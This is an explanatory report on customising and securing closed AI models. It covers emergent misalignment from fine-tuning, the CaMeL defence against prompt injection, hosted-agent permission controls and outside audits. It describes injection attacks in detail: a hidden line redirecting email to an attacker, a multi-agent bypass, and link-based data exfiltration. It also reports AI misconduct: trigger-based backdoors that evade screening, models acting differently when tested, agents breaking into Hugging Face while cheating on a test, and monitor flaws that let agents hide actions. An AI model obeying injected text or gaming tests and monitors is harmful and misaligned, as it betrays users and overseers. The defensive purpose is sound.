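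In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues found that very small weight changes can make a model broadly misaligned. They trained open-weight models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous sports tips. Up to 40% of the answers were then misaligned, and a single rank-one adapter could produce the effect. In *Narrow Misalignment Is Hard, Emergent Misalignment Is Easy* (2025), members of the same group trained a model to give bad advice only about medicine, but they had to penalise it for changing on other subjects. Without the penalty, training produced general harmfulness, which fitted the examples with a smaller change to the weights. This complements OpenAI's explanation, because a general change requires less adjustment if the model already has a direction that represents a malicious character.

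These experiments used deliberately bad data, but an operator could produce a weaker form of the same effect by accident, for instance by training on old chats in which sales staff had misled customers about their rights. To notice, the operator would need to test the tuned model on subjects far from its own product.

### How providers screen fine-tuned models

Fine-tuning can weaken the safeguards a provider has trained into a model, sometimes even when the customer's examples are harmless. OpenAI therefore tests each model after fine-tuning. OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* lists 13 test categories, including hate, threats, sexual content involving minors, and instructions for self-harm or illegal acts. OpenAI blocks the model from deployment if the failed answers in any category exceed that category's threshold. The customer learns which categories failed and can add examples to correct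 them. OpenAI also monitors how customers use models that pass.

Such a test works best for harms on its list. Betley and colleagues could query their misaligned models through the API, so whatever checks OpenAI ran at the time did not block them. The current list has no category for deceiving users or for hostility to humans in general, although some answers of that kind would fall under threats or illegal acts. Betley and colleagues also trained a model that became misaligned only when the prompt contained a certain trigger. A screening test without the trigger would pass that model.

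A provider can still withdraw a bad model that has passed its tests. With open weights, it is up to the company that does the training to run these checks, and nobody can force it to.

### Fine-tuning offers in late 2026

Microsoft's extended schedule helps only existing customers. For everyone else, training ends when the base model retires, and Microsoft's June schedule put those retirements between 1 and 16 October 2026. In May, Microsoft announced that reinforcement fine-tuning of GPT-5 was generally available on Foundry, but "gated", so customers need approval. GPT-5 is the newest OpenAI model that an outside company could tune through either platform, and the base model is scheduled to retire from Foundry in February 2027.

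Arize notes that Anthropic never offered self-serve fine-tuning. Sawers reported in May 2026 that companies could still tune Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service and Gemini through Google's Vertex AI. Amazon introduced Claude fine-tuning in 2024 for Claude 3 Haiku, a small model that is now several generations old, so an operator should check which versions each service covers before planning a product around it.

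Open-weight models have become the main alternative. Microsoft lists versions of Llama, Phi and Mistral among the models customers can train on Foundry, and according to Arize, specialised services such as Together AI charge well under a dollar per million training tokens. Tinker, which Thinking Machines launched in October 2025, trains LoRA adapters on open-weight models and lets customers download the adapters. The shop could then run the adapter on its own server, change the adapter's strength, or compute a task vector. It would also have to maintain the server and replace the provider's safety checks.

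A few companies train far more than OpenAI's service ever allowed. Arize describes how Cursor improved the model that suggests code as programmers type. Cursor received over 400 million requests a day and could train on whether users accepted its suggestions. Each new version took 1.5 to 2 hours. The model then made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. Arize concludes that the other 99% of teams should improve their prompts, tools and tests instead. Arize sells software for this, but the advice is sensible for a shop with a few thousand chats a month.

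### When a modifier becomes a provider under EU law

A company that retrains a model can take on legal duties. The EU's AI Act imposes obligations on the "provider" of a general-purpose model, a legal term that can include an operator. Under an indicative threshold in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

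Companies often don't know that original figure for a closed model. If they can't estimate it, the guidelines set the threshold at a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones, and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The new provider of a model without systemic risk has duties only for the modification, such as documenting it and summarising the added training data. The new provider of a model with systemic risk takes on all the duties for that category.

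Hardly any operator will reach the threshold. Meta trained Llama 3.1 on about 15 trillion tokens, so a company that fully retrained it with the same computing per token would need around 5 trillion tokens to reach the threshold. The shop's 1.5 million training tokens are less than a millionth of that. The threshold is based on the amount of computing, not on how much the model's behaviour changes, so a run like the one that made GPT-4o misaligned also falls far below it.

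The Act has a separate rule for finished AI systems, which can apply even if the weights don't change. If the shop repurposed its support assistant to screen job applicants, a high-risk use, it could become the provider of a high-risk system by changing only the prompt.

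## Orchestration around a closed model: the CaMeL agent design

An agent is a model that repeatedly calls a tool, reads the result and chooses the next call. Much of what it reads comes from strangers, who can hide instructions in an email, a web page or a shared file. Fabian Stelzer used this attack, called indirect prompt injection, to put an advertisement into Grok's answers. The attack can do more harm when the agent can send email or pay out money.

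Training and filters reduce an attacker's chance of success but do not eliminate it. Willison argues in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025) that a defence that stops 99% of attacks is useless in security, because attackers will look for the remaining 1%.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) introduced CaMeL, short for "capabilities for machine learning". An injected instruction may still mislead a model inside CaMeL, but the program around the model prevents that instruction from starting a new action. The design needs no access to logits, activations or weights, so an operator can build it around a closed API model.

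### One task, step by step

Suppose Anna tells her assistant, "Send Bob the notes from Tuesday's meeting. His address is in the notes." Somebody has pasted a supplier's report into those notes, and the report contains a hidden instruction for any assistant to use eve@supplier.example as Bob's address and to send the customer list there too.

An ordinary agent would open the notes, read the hidden line with everything else, and then decide what to do. CaMeL divides the work between two models. A planning model reads only Anna's request and the descriptions of the tools, and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python:

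```
notes = get_notes("Tuesday")
address = ask_reader("Find Bob's email address", notes, Email)
send_email(to=address, subject="Tuesday's notes", body=notes)
```

The second line calls a reading model, which has no tools and must return an email address. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and stores each result as a variable. The planning model never receives the notes or the address.

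The instruction to send the customer list fails even if it completely controls the reading model's output, because the planning model finished writing the program before the interpreter opened the notes, and no line of the program fetches that list.

The false address is harder to stop. The reading model may return Eve's email address, which is valid, and the plan included sending an email from the start. Willison, who proposed the division into two models in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (2023), acknowledges that his version, which would have sent the notes to Eve, had this flaw.

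CaMeL therefore also tracks data. Its interpreter tags each value with its source and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their tags, which Debenedetti and colleagues call capabilities.

| Value | Source | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Subject line | Planning model's program | Anyone |
| Notes | Shared file | People with access to the file |
| Address | Reading model, from the shared file | People with access to the file |

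Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that checks the call, its inputs and their tags, then allows or denies it. One policy might allow an email only if the recipient's address comes from a trusted source, such as Anna's contacts. Another might allow it only if the recipient already has permission to read the text in the body. An email to Eve fails both policies, so the interpreter blocks it or asks Anna to decide.

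The rule about readers lets an email to Bob's real address through because he has access to the file. But that address comes from the same untrusted file as Eve's, so the rule about sources interrupts Anna even when there is no attack, unless Bob is in her contacts.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) models such agents mathematically. It includes a theorem that changes to data labelled untrusted cannot influence any value that tests as trusted. The guarantee depends on correct labels. If Anna's company labels the whole notes folder as trusted, the hidden line becomes trusted too.

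### Results and costs on AgentDojo

AgentDojo is a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in four settings: office work, banking, travel and Slack messaging. It also hides instructions for 35 attack goals, such as sending a malicious link to another user, in the data the agent's tools return. Debenedetti and colleagues reported that CaMeL completed 77% of the ordinary tasks with its security guarantee, while an undefended agent completed 84%. CaMeL typically used nearly three times as many tokens.

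Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, ran newer models on a version of AgentDojo in which one agent passes subtasks to several specialised agents. They paired each task with each attack goal from the same setting, giving 949 attempts per model. The table shows how many attacks succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% |
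| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% |

GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without CaMeL, but this doesn't show that recent models no longer need it. AgentDojo's attacks are fixed, while a real attacker can keep changing the wording. Peters-Gill and colleagues point to a large competition-style test with adaptive attacks, in which every frontier model failed at least sometimes. Even for these fixed attacks, zero successes in 949 attempts is statistically compatible with a true success rate of up to 0.4%. Flash Lite's low attack success rate is probably because it was often too weak to carry out the attacker's instructions. It completed only 28% of the ordinary tasks.

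The experiment ran CaMeL without any policies, so it tested the separation of planning from reading but not the rules that would stop an email to Eve. Even then, hardly any attacks succeeded, so AgentDojo's attacks evidently depend mostly on adding new actions. We know much less about how well CaMeL's policies work against attackers who only corrupt a value.

The loss of usefulness was larger here than in the original paper. On AssetOpsBench, a set of multi-step professional tasks for groups of agents, CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. One difficulty is that the planning model has to write code that handles a tool's result before anyone has seen it. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to fully describe every tool's output format before CaMeL worked reasonably well. An operator needs to do this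 only once for each tool.

### What the design leaves open

Someone has to write and update the policies. A strict policy interrupts users with questions, and a loose one lets data out. Willison, who has worked on application security for two decades, writes that he finds such rules hard to think through and is nervous about asking ordinary users to do it.

A correct program can also pass on false content. Suppose the supplier's hidden line gives a false budget figure, and Anna asks for a summary to be sent to Bob. The reading model includes the figure, and the interpreter sends Bob the summary. Every tag is right and Anna chose the recipient, but a policy can only check where a value came from and where it is going, not whether it is true.

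An attacker can sometimes choose between actions that the plan already contains. If the program alerts a manager whenever the notes mention a complaint, an attacker can trigger the alert by adding a false complaint. Some requests also don't fit the design, such as "do whatever Bob asks for in his email", because the planning model would have to read the email to write the plan.

The largest gap for the shop is that CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted, so a customer who argues for an undeserved refund is writing directly to the planning model. CaMeL can stop a malicious web page from misusing the customer's session, but the shop still needs a refund policy that customers can't argue their way around.

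### Agents that instruct other agents

CaMeL's protection can disappear when one protected agent gives instructions to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with three GPT-5.2 agents, each running CaMeL without policies. A user asked the coordinating agent to send Julie a summary of some job applicants on Slack. A database agent fetched the records, one of which contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address.

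The coordinating agent's program inserted the summary into a sentence, "Send this summary to Julie via Slack", and passed the result to a notification agent. That agent's planning model treated the whole text, including the planted instruction, as its user's request, so it added an email to the attacker. The database and coordinating agents ran the same programs as they would have without the attack.

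Only about nine of 4,745 attack attempts got past CaMeL in their benchmark, and all of them worked this way. Peters-Gill and colleagues also prove that in any system with more than one agent and at least one tool that returns untrusted data, some request exists for which that data can change an agent's plan. The proof assumes that agents can include earlier results in the instructions they give each other, which is normal in such systems.

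The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into an instruction and a set of variables. The interpreter rejects any instruction that depends on a tool's output, so the summary has to be passed as a variable, which is hidden from the receiving agent's planning model. No attack succeeded against this version. Multi-CaMeL lowered success on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the two strongest models.

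CaMeL checks one tool call at a time, so it has no natural way to require that something happens later. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a security team whose agent must close or escalate every incident ticket before it finishes. Its system turns the planning model's program into a diagram of all its possible paths and checks each path before any tool runs. If a path breaks the rule, the system returns it to the planning model as a counterexample, and the model tries to repair the program. This avoids starting a long task that a policy would stop near the end. However, the system can reject safe programs, because it assumes that a loop may run any number of times.

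A simpler approach is to give the agent a narrower job. In June 2025, eleven researchers from organisations including IBM, ETH Zurich, Google and Microsoft published a set of design patterns that deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, reports that they consider better security worth the loss of flexibility.

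### Impossible actions and unchanged tendencies

CaMeL is an elaborate example of controlling a model's actions with program logic. A program can make an action impossible whatever text the model produces, but it cannot change the model's knowledge or what it tends to write. The reading model in Anna's case is as easily misled inside CaMeL as outside it. Simpler measures vary in how fully they rule out an action.

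**Least-privilege tools** can rule out some actions completely. The shop would do better to give its assistant a refund tool with no inputs than one that takes any order number and any amount. The tool with no inputs refunds the logged-in customer's current order, at most once and for no more than the price paid. The model then cannot refund somebody else's order, because the tool doesn't accept an order number. It can still refund the current order when it shouldn't.

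A **sandbox** is a closed environment in which an agent runs code. The software around it controls which files and network addresses the code can reach. An agent without network access cannot send data out while it works, but it can still delete the files it has access to or write a faulty program that somebody later runs elsewhere.

**Human approval** blocks an action until someone agrees to it, so it is only as reliable as that person. Suppose the shop's staff approve 40 refunds a day and one request in a thousand is fraudulent. They will see a fraudulent request about once every 25 days, among nearly a thousand honest ones, and may have stopped reading carefully by then. Debenedetti and colleagues list this fatigue among CaMeL's weaknesses, because its policies also end in questions to the user.

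**Routing** sends different requests to different models. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* recommends considering this because simple steps don't need the most capable model. Routing can change the answers a customer gets, but it doesn't change any model's tendencies. A fixed rule can guarantee that certain requests never reach a certain model. If a classifier chooses the route, as with the fallback models that take over after a refusal, some requests will go to the wrong model.

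Adding any of these to a product can change its answers unpredictably, as with other stacked wrappers. But a missing tool remains unavailable however they are combined.

### Agents that the provider runs

An operator has these guarantees only if its own program runs the agent's loop, or if the company that runs the loop offers equivalent controls. In 2026, both large providers began selling services that run the loop. Anthropic launched Claude Managed Agents in beta on 8 April, and OpenAI launched the Agents API on 10 September.

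With the Agents API, the operator chooses the model, the tools and where the agent's code runs. OpenAI manages the sessions and the order of the work, recovers from failures and summarises old context. The operator also writes instructions, which OpenAI appends to its own base instructions. An agent can split a task among subagents if the operator allows it.

Since October, an agent in Claude Managed Agents can write a workflow, which is a program that runs many other agents and combines their results. Anthropic's server executes it. As in CaMeL, a model writes the program. Multi-CaMeL was designed to address the problem of tracking where values passed between agents came from, and Anthropic's announcement of workflows doesn't mention any such tracking.

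Operators can still set some firm limits by removing a tool, capping a session's spending, or running the sandbox on their own computers. The operator also controls any tools that run in its own application. If the shop's refund function is such a tool, the hosted agent can only request a refund, and the shop's code determines whether to issue it.

The Agents API stores the session, including the conversation, on OpenAI's servers even when the sandbox runs on the operator's computers. Wherever the sandbox runs, the API offers data residency only in the United States and is not eligible for zero data retention.

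### Automatic review of tool calls

Providers have also begun to replace human approval with approval by a model. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, used to offer one mode that often asked the user for approval and another with full access and little oversight. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the alternative OpenAI released in April, in which a separate agent answers the approval requests.

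The reviewer checks an action only when the main agent asks to cross its sandbox boundary, for example to run a command with wider permissions. According to OpenAI, auto-review doesn't enlarge the sandbox or turn on network access. After a denial, the main agent has to find a safer way or ask the user. The user can override the denial for one retry of that exact action, but according to OpenAI's *Auto-review*, the reviewer also checks the retry and can deny it again.

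On 30 October, OpenAI added a similar option to the Agents API. A model approves or denies supported requests based on the conversation's intent and the risk, and the operator pays for its tokens. Operators that build agents on the ordinary Responses API don't get Codex's reviewer. OpenAI advises those working on security testing to build their own check that compares each action with the agreed scope and blocks the action if the review times out.

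Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, has an "auto mode" with two checks. As Anthropic describes it, a probe scans tool results for injected instructions and adds a warning to the context if it finds any. A classifier running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 then judges each action before it happens.

Managed Agents received its own version on 10 September. Anthropic's *Permission policies* lists three settings that an operator can choose for each tool.

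| Setting | What happens to a tool call |
|---|---|
| always_allow | It runs |
| always_ask | The session waits for the operator's approval |
| auto | Anthropic's server runs it, denies it or asks the operator |

A tool uses the automatic setting only if the operator selects it. Built-in tools, including command execution, default to always_allow. Tools from outside servers connected through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) default to always_ask, so a new tool added to such a server can't run unnoticed.

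Under the automatic setting, the operator cannot overrule a denial and receives only the code "high_risk". The agent gets an error message and continues.

Wrong approvals are a greater danger for the shop. A clear request from the user can lead Anthropic's server to allow a call it would otherwise deny. The server ignores apparent requests in web pages, tool results and messages between agents, which closes the route that attackers took in the three-agent experiment. But it treats every user message as the shop's own intent. If the shop forwards its customers' messages as user messages, a customer's demand for a refund counts as the shop's own request. Anthropic therefore advises always_ask for any tool that customers shouldn't be able to use without review.

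Automatic review by a model makes harmful actions rarer and avoids the boredom a person would feel by the thousandth request. It can't make those actions impossible, because an attacker may find wording that gets one approved. The shop should use it on top of narrow tools and a restricted sandbox. An operator that runs the loop itself can use fixed rules instead. The Claude Agent SDK, Anthropic's software kit for this purpose, lets the operator's own code deny any tool call, and the operator's other deny rules still apply to calls that code approves.

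### Fetch limits and inference hooks

Some of the providers' new controls are fixed rules. An agent that can open web pages can leak data without sending a message. An attacker might inject an instruction to open a page on the attacker's site whose address ends with the customer's phone number, then read the number in the site's log.

Since 7 October 2026, the fetch tool in Managed Agents has opened only addresses that have already appeared in a user's message, in search results or in a page it fetched earlier. It won't open an address the model has made up itself, so this leak is impossible with that tool. Addresses in the system prompt don't count either. If the shop puts the address of its returns policy there, the fetch fails until the shop also puts the address in a user message.

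The rule has a gap, because links on fetched pages do count. An attacker's page could offer ten links, one for each digit, and tell the agent to open them in the order the digits appear in the phone number. The shop can close this gap by listing the domains its agent may visit, an option Anthropic added in August. In OpenAI's hosted browser, the operator's application handles website access approvals.

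Inference hooks let a customer screen prompts inside the provider's own products. A company that uses Claude's chat application, Cowork or Claude Code can connect its own security server. Anthropic holds each prompt the company has chosen to cover until that server allows or denies it, and a denied prompt never reaches the model. The company can choose what happens if its server fails, and Anthropic logs every denial. The feature left beta on 20 October, but only for organisations on the Claude Enterprise plan. The hook does not allow or deny the tool calls that follow an approved prompt.

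### Who decides in a hosted agent

| Decision | Claude Managed Agents | OpenAI Agents API |
|---|---|---|
| Model and tools | Operator | Operator |
| Instructions | Operator | Operator, after OpenAI's base instructions |
| Running the agent's loop | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Place where code runs | Operator | Operator |
| Risk of a tool call under automatic review | Anthropic's server | Reviewing model |
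| Calls to tools in the operator's application | Operator | Operator |
| Websites the agent may open | Operator, within Anthropic's fetch rule | Operator's application, in the hosted browser |

None of these settings separates the model that plans from the text it reads, so an operator that wants CaMeL's protection has to build it. The operator can run its own interpreter and call closed models through the ordinary API. The planning and reading models can come from different companies. Willison notes that a small reading model could run on the user's computer, so the provider of the planning model never receives the private documents.

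An operator could also put the whole CaMeL program behind a single tool in its own application and let a hosted agent call that tool. The tool would need to receive Anna's original request directly from the application, because the hosted agent might already have read something harmful and changed the wording. It should return only a fixed status such as "sent", since any text from the notes would enter the hosted agent's context.

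## What outside auditors can check with each kind of access

The shop can't read a closed model's full reasoning, see any text the provider has added before the shop's prompt, or examine the classifiers that screen its customers' messages. For all of these, it has to trust the provider or someone else who has checked.

In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), Casper, Ezell and colleagues sort audits by the auditor's level of access. With black-box access, the auditor sends inputs and reads outputs, as any API customer does. White-box access adds the weights, activations and gradients, and lets the auditor fine-tune the model. Grey-box access is anything in between, such as access to log probabilities. Outside-the-box access covers information about how the developer built and deployed the system, including source code, training data and internal test results.

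| Auditor's method | Black-box | White-box | Outside-the-box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test questions and hand-written attacks | Yes | Yes | No |
| Attacks calculated from gradients | No | Yes | No |
| Reading or changing activations | No | Yes | No |
| Fine-tuning to bring out hidden abilities | No | Yes | No |
| Checking training data and methods | No | No | Yes |

### What each kind of access adds

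Queries can reveal a failure but can't rule one out, because nobody can try every possible input. Black-box auditors have to guess which inputs matter, and a developer that knows their questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. These auditors also can't test the parts of a system separately. If Claude refuses a dangerous request, the refusal may come from the model or from a classifier in front of it. If the model relies on the classifier, dangerous requests that the classifier misses can get through. Asking the model for its reasons isn't a reliable way to find out, since a model's explanation often doesn't match the computation that produced the answer.

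White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. Gradients show how a small change to the input would affect the output, so the auditor's software can move towards a successful attack instead of trying prompts blindly. This works for text, though it is harder than with images because a word can't change by a tiny amount. Casper and colleagues note that researchers found several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 by calculating them on open-weight models and then trying them on the closed ones.

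An auditor can also attack the activations directly, which may expose a failure that no known prompt triggers. Such a failure is only a warning, because there may be no input that produces those activations. Fine-tuning tests whether safety training removed a harmful ability or only hid it. A small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training almost completely.

Casper and colleagues use sycophancy to show why access to a model's internals is useful. An auditor who wants to know whether a model changes its answers to suit a user's politics can query it and compare its answers to self-described conservatives and liberals, but only for the questions tried. With access to activations, the auditor can train a probe to tell the two groups of users apart. If the probe fails, that is stronger evidence that the model isn't adapting to their politics at all.

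If a simple probe fails to find information, that is stronger evidence that the model lacks it, but still not proof, because the probe can miss information stored in a complicated form. If the probe succeeds, the auditor still doesn't know whether the model uses the information. In AxBench, vectors that detected concepts very well were poor at steering the model towards them.

Documents mainly help the auditor decide where to look. If a narrow group wrote the training examples, the model may have picked up their biases. Researchers who could examine widely used training datasets found hateful and child-abuse-related content that others had overlooked. Internal test results save the auditor from repeating work and show whether the developer knew about a problem and what it did next.

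Casper and colleagues draw these arguments from existing research. They did not give auditors different kinds of access to the same model and compare their findings, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

### The case for queries as the minimum

In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) argue that any meaningful audit needs at least black-box access, which they compare to crash-testing a car. Models that share training data, a training procedure or an architecture can still behave very differently, so an auditor who examines only these can't say how the finished system will act. Around 2017, for instance, a formula behind Facebook's news feed gave emoji reactions five times the weight of likes. An auditor who read the formula could have questioned it, but would have struggled to calculate from it how much more misinformation users would see.

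Queries also reveal fewer trade secrets than other kinds of access. Auditors can run them before release, on situations that haven't happened yet, and can reuse them when the developer changes the model.

Cen and Alur accept that auditors can learn nothing from queries about a developer's intentions or working practices, and little about how to repair a fault. They disagree with Casper and colleagues mostly about how much more access auditors need. Cen and Alur think auditors often don't need access to the whole training process, while Casper and colleagues want deeper access wherever the public needs a high level of scrutiny.

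Cen and Alur treat an audit as a hypothesis test to decide how much evidence it needs. Somebody must first choose which hypothesis to presume true. Suppose a rule allows an assistant to promise an improper refund in at most one conversation in 1,000, and the auditor runs 1,000 test conversations.

If the auditor assumes that the assistant complies and accepts no more than a 5% risk of wrongly failing it, the assistant fails only after four bad promises. An assistant that breaks the rule twice as often as allowed would then pass about 86% of the time. If the auditor assumes that the assistant doesn't comply, even a test with no bad promises is too little evidence to pass it, because an assistant exactly at the limit has a 37% chance of the same result. To pass, the operator would need 2,995 conversations without a bad promise.

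A company gains by disclosing little if an audit presumes it is compliant, but has a reason to supply evidence if the audit presumes it is not. Cen and Alur point out that New York City's law on automated hiring tools requires "statistically significant" bias audits but doesn't specify which presumption applies.

Cen and Alur overstate the case when they write that the results of black-box audits "are guaranteed to be faithful" to how the system behaves in practice. This is true only if customers get the same system as the auditor and it behaves the same way during a test. OpenAI already applies stricter limits to accounts it considers higher risk, so an auditor's account may get different answers from an operator's. Models may also behave differently when they recognise a test, as Apollo Research, a safety organisation, found in earlier work with OpenAI. Cen and Alur list protection against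 manipulated audits as future work.

### Finding the component responsible

Even a faithful test may not show what caused the result. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem for researchers. A closed product may contain several models, a hidden system prompt, filters, a search tool and a calculator. If it solves an arithmetic problem, the calculator may have done the arithmetic. If two products give different answers, the cause may be their hidden prompts, since small changes in wording can alter a model's answers considerably. Operators using the API write their own system prompts, which removes some of this uncertainty, but they can't see everything the provider adds.

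Closed products also change over time. Michaelov and colleagues cite a test of recognising prime numbers in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 scores differed by as much as 60% between the March and June 2023 versions. Nobody can repeat that comparison, because OpenAI has withdrawn both versions of GPT-3.5.

A third difficulty is that the output text omits most of what the model computed. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who forgets her pillow and fills an old sweater with something instead. A researcher can test whether a model's predictions reflect the physical world by checking whether it gives "leaves" a higher probability than "water". If the product returns only its first choice, and that is some other word, the researcher can't tell which of the two was more probable. Asking the model which word is better tests a different skill, answering questions about language, and favours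 heavily fine-tuned models.

They conclude that closed models are generally unsuitable for evaluating or comparing models, or for explaining their behaviour. They make an exception for existence proofs. One harmful answer proves that the product can give such an answer, whichever component caused it. That may be enough for an auditor to warn the public, but the auditor needs more evidence to tell whether a repair addressed the cause.

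Camargo proves that the cause of a model's behaviour can be impossible to identify from its outputs. Suppose a model recommends kettle brand A in 40% of its answers and brand B in 60%, and the provider secretly wants A to get 70%. The provider can add ln(0.7/0.4), about 0.56, to A's logit and ln(0.3/0.6), about −0.69, to B's. In general, if P is the model's own probability for a token and Q is the desired one, adding ln(Q/P) to each token's logit produces exactly Q. This works for any target, provided the model already gave each wanted token some probability.

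Another provider could train a model that recommends A 70% of the time without any intervention. The two services would give identical answers, so an auditor could not tell them apart with any number of queries.

Outputs can still reveal that a service favours one brand. An auditor could ask for the same comparison with the brands in both orders, then repeat it in other languages and from different accounts. With a reference copy of the model, the auditor could also check whether the public service behaves differently, but not find out why. Camargo does not test any real service and says he has no evidence that major providers secretly steer answers for political or commercial reasons.

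Grok's July posts show how hard it is for outsiders to find the cause of a change in behaviour. Users noticed the change from the outputs alone, but Willison, who had only the published prompt, suspected different lines from the ones xAI later blamed. The New York Times made more progress investigating Grok's politics because it could set the system prompt itself through the API. Controlling even one component therefore helps an auditor find a cause.

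Camargo proposes attestation to reduce the uncertainty. Secure hardware would sign digital fingerprints of the weights, the steering rules, the sampling settings and the serving code, along with the time. An auditor could then confirm that customers were using the same system it had examined, without the provider having to publish its secrets. Somebody would still have to read the rules to judge whether they are fair, because a signature only proves which rules were running.

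### Access under the provider's supervision

Casper and colleagues suggest supervised access as an option between ordinary API access and a full copy of the weights. An auditor could send code to the provider's servers, where it would run on the model and return results without releasing the weights. Researchers can already work this way on open-weight models through NDIF, but Michaelov and colleagues know of no closed model whose internal states are available. Alternatively, auditors could develop their tests on a mock model and mock data, and the provider would run the finished tests on the real ones.

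The hard part is deciding which results are safe to return to auditors. A small subset of the weights probably reveals little about the model, but the products of weights and activations may let someone reconstruct it. Casper and colleagues therefore want a procedure for settling disputes over individual requests.

As far as was publicly known in 2024, researcher access programmes such as OpenAI's Red Teaming Network gave outsiders only black-box access and limited documents, according to Casper and colleagues. Researchers outside such programmes risked losing their accounts or facing legal action if they tried to break a product's safeguards. Many speakers at an October 2024 workshop therefore called for "safe harbours", legal and technical protections for evaluators, according to Freedom to Tinker's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations (Part 1)* (2024).

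Governments have had somewhat better access. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) says the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) received early access to ChatGPT Agent, which helped its team understand the system's design. The team later found two security flaws in the released product, but at first thought they were useless because other protections blocked them. It then combined the flaws with an attack that hijacked the agent. The combined attack worked about half the time and could have given an attacker control of the computer systems the agent could reach in that session.

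Other auditors have worked mainly from documents. In October 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and their risks, reviewed an Anthropic report on the danger of sabotage by its models. Anthropic gave METR the unredacted report, a draft of its internal review and written answers, and let METR interview key employees. For a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, METR received five passages missing from the public version and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR could therefore judge whether the missing passages mattered, but it depended largely on what Anthropic chose to share.

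### Embedded evaluators since September 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. On 12 September, after this and similar incidents became public, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to place independent evaluators inside his company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to do the same and to give the evaluators "employee-like access".

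OpenAI had already tried a small version of this. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that METR and Redwood Research, another safety nonprofit, each sent one researcher for three weeks from 21 July. The two found several new weaknesses in the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. Nobody could have found this by querying GPT through the public API, so it is good evidence for giving auditors deeper access. OpenAI says it has fixed all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood haven't verified the fixes.

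Anthropic announced METR's new access on 15 October. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* give the details. OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* describes the terms for Apollo.

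| | METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July–August | METR at Anthropic, October | Apollo at OpenAI, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | Two | Six | Six |
| Material | Internal code and documentation | Internal systems, roughly as for Anthropic's own risk teams | Relevant code, data and training records; queries to unfinished models |
| Staff | Some technical staff | Anthropic encourages staff to share information | Staff approved by OpenAI |
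| Limits | Escorted visits on OpenAI's devices | No customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Agreed claims, models and periods |
| Publication | Broad summary; evaluators couldn't disclose redactions | No prior approval; METR can publicly dispute redactions | Own conclusions, but OpenAI can limit the published evidence |

METR's position at Anthropic comes closest to the September pledges, but METR is the only evaluator in the highest of the three tiers Anthropic is setting up. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is in the lowest tier, where evaluators examine narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. METR has since published reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August risk report. It was already reviewing such reports before it had an office at Anthropic, so these reviews alone don't show how much the closer access adds.

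OpenAI's assessors can receive much of the material that Casper and colleagues wanted auditors to have. Depending on the assessment, this includes unfinished versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will analyse OpenAI's models during training. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement-learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's alignment tests. Apollo will test whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

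Critics object to how narrowly OpenAI has defined each task. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff, that no standards exist yet for such work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of assessors in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* but concludes, correctly on the published terms, that the programme doesn't meet Altman's pledge.

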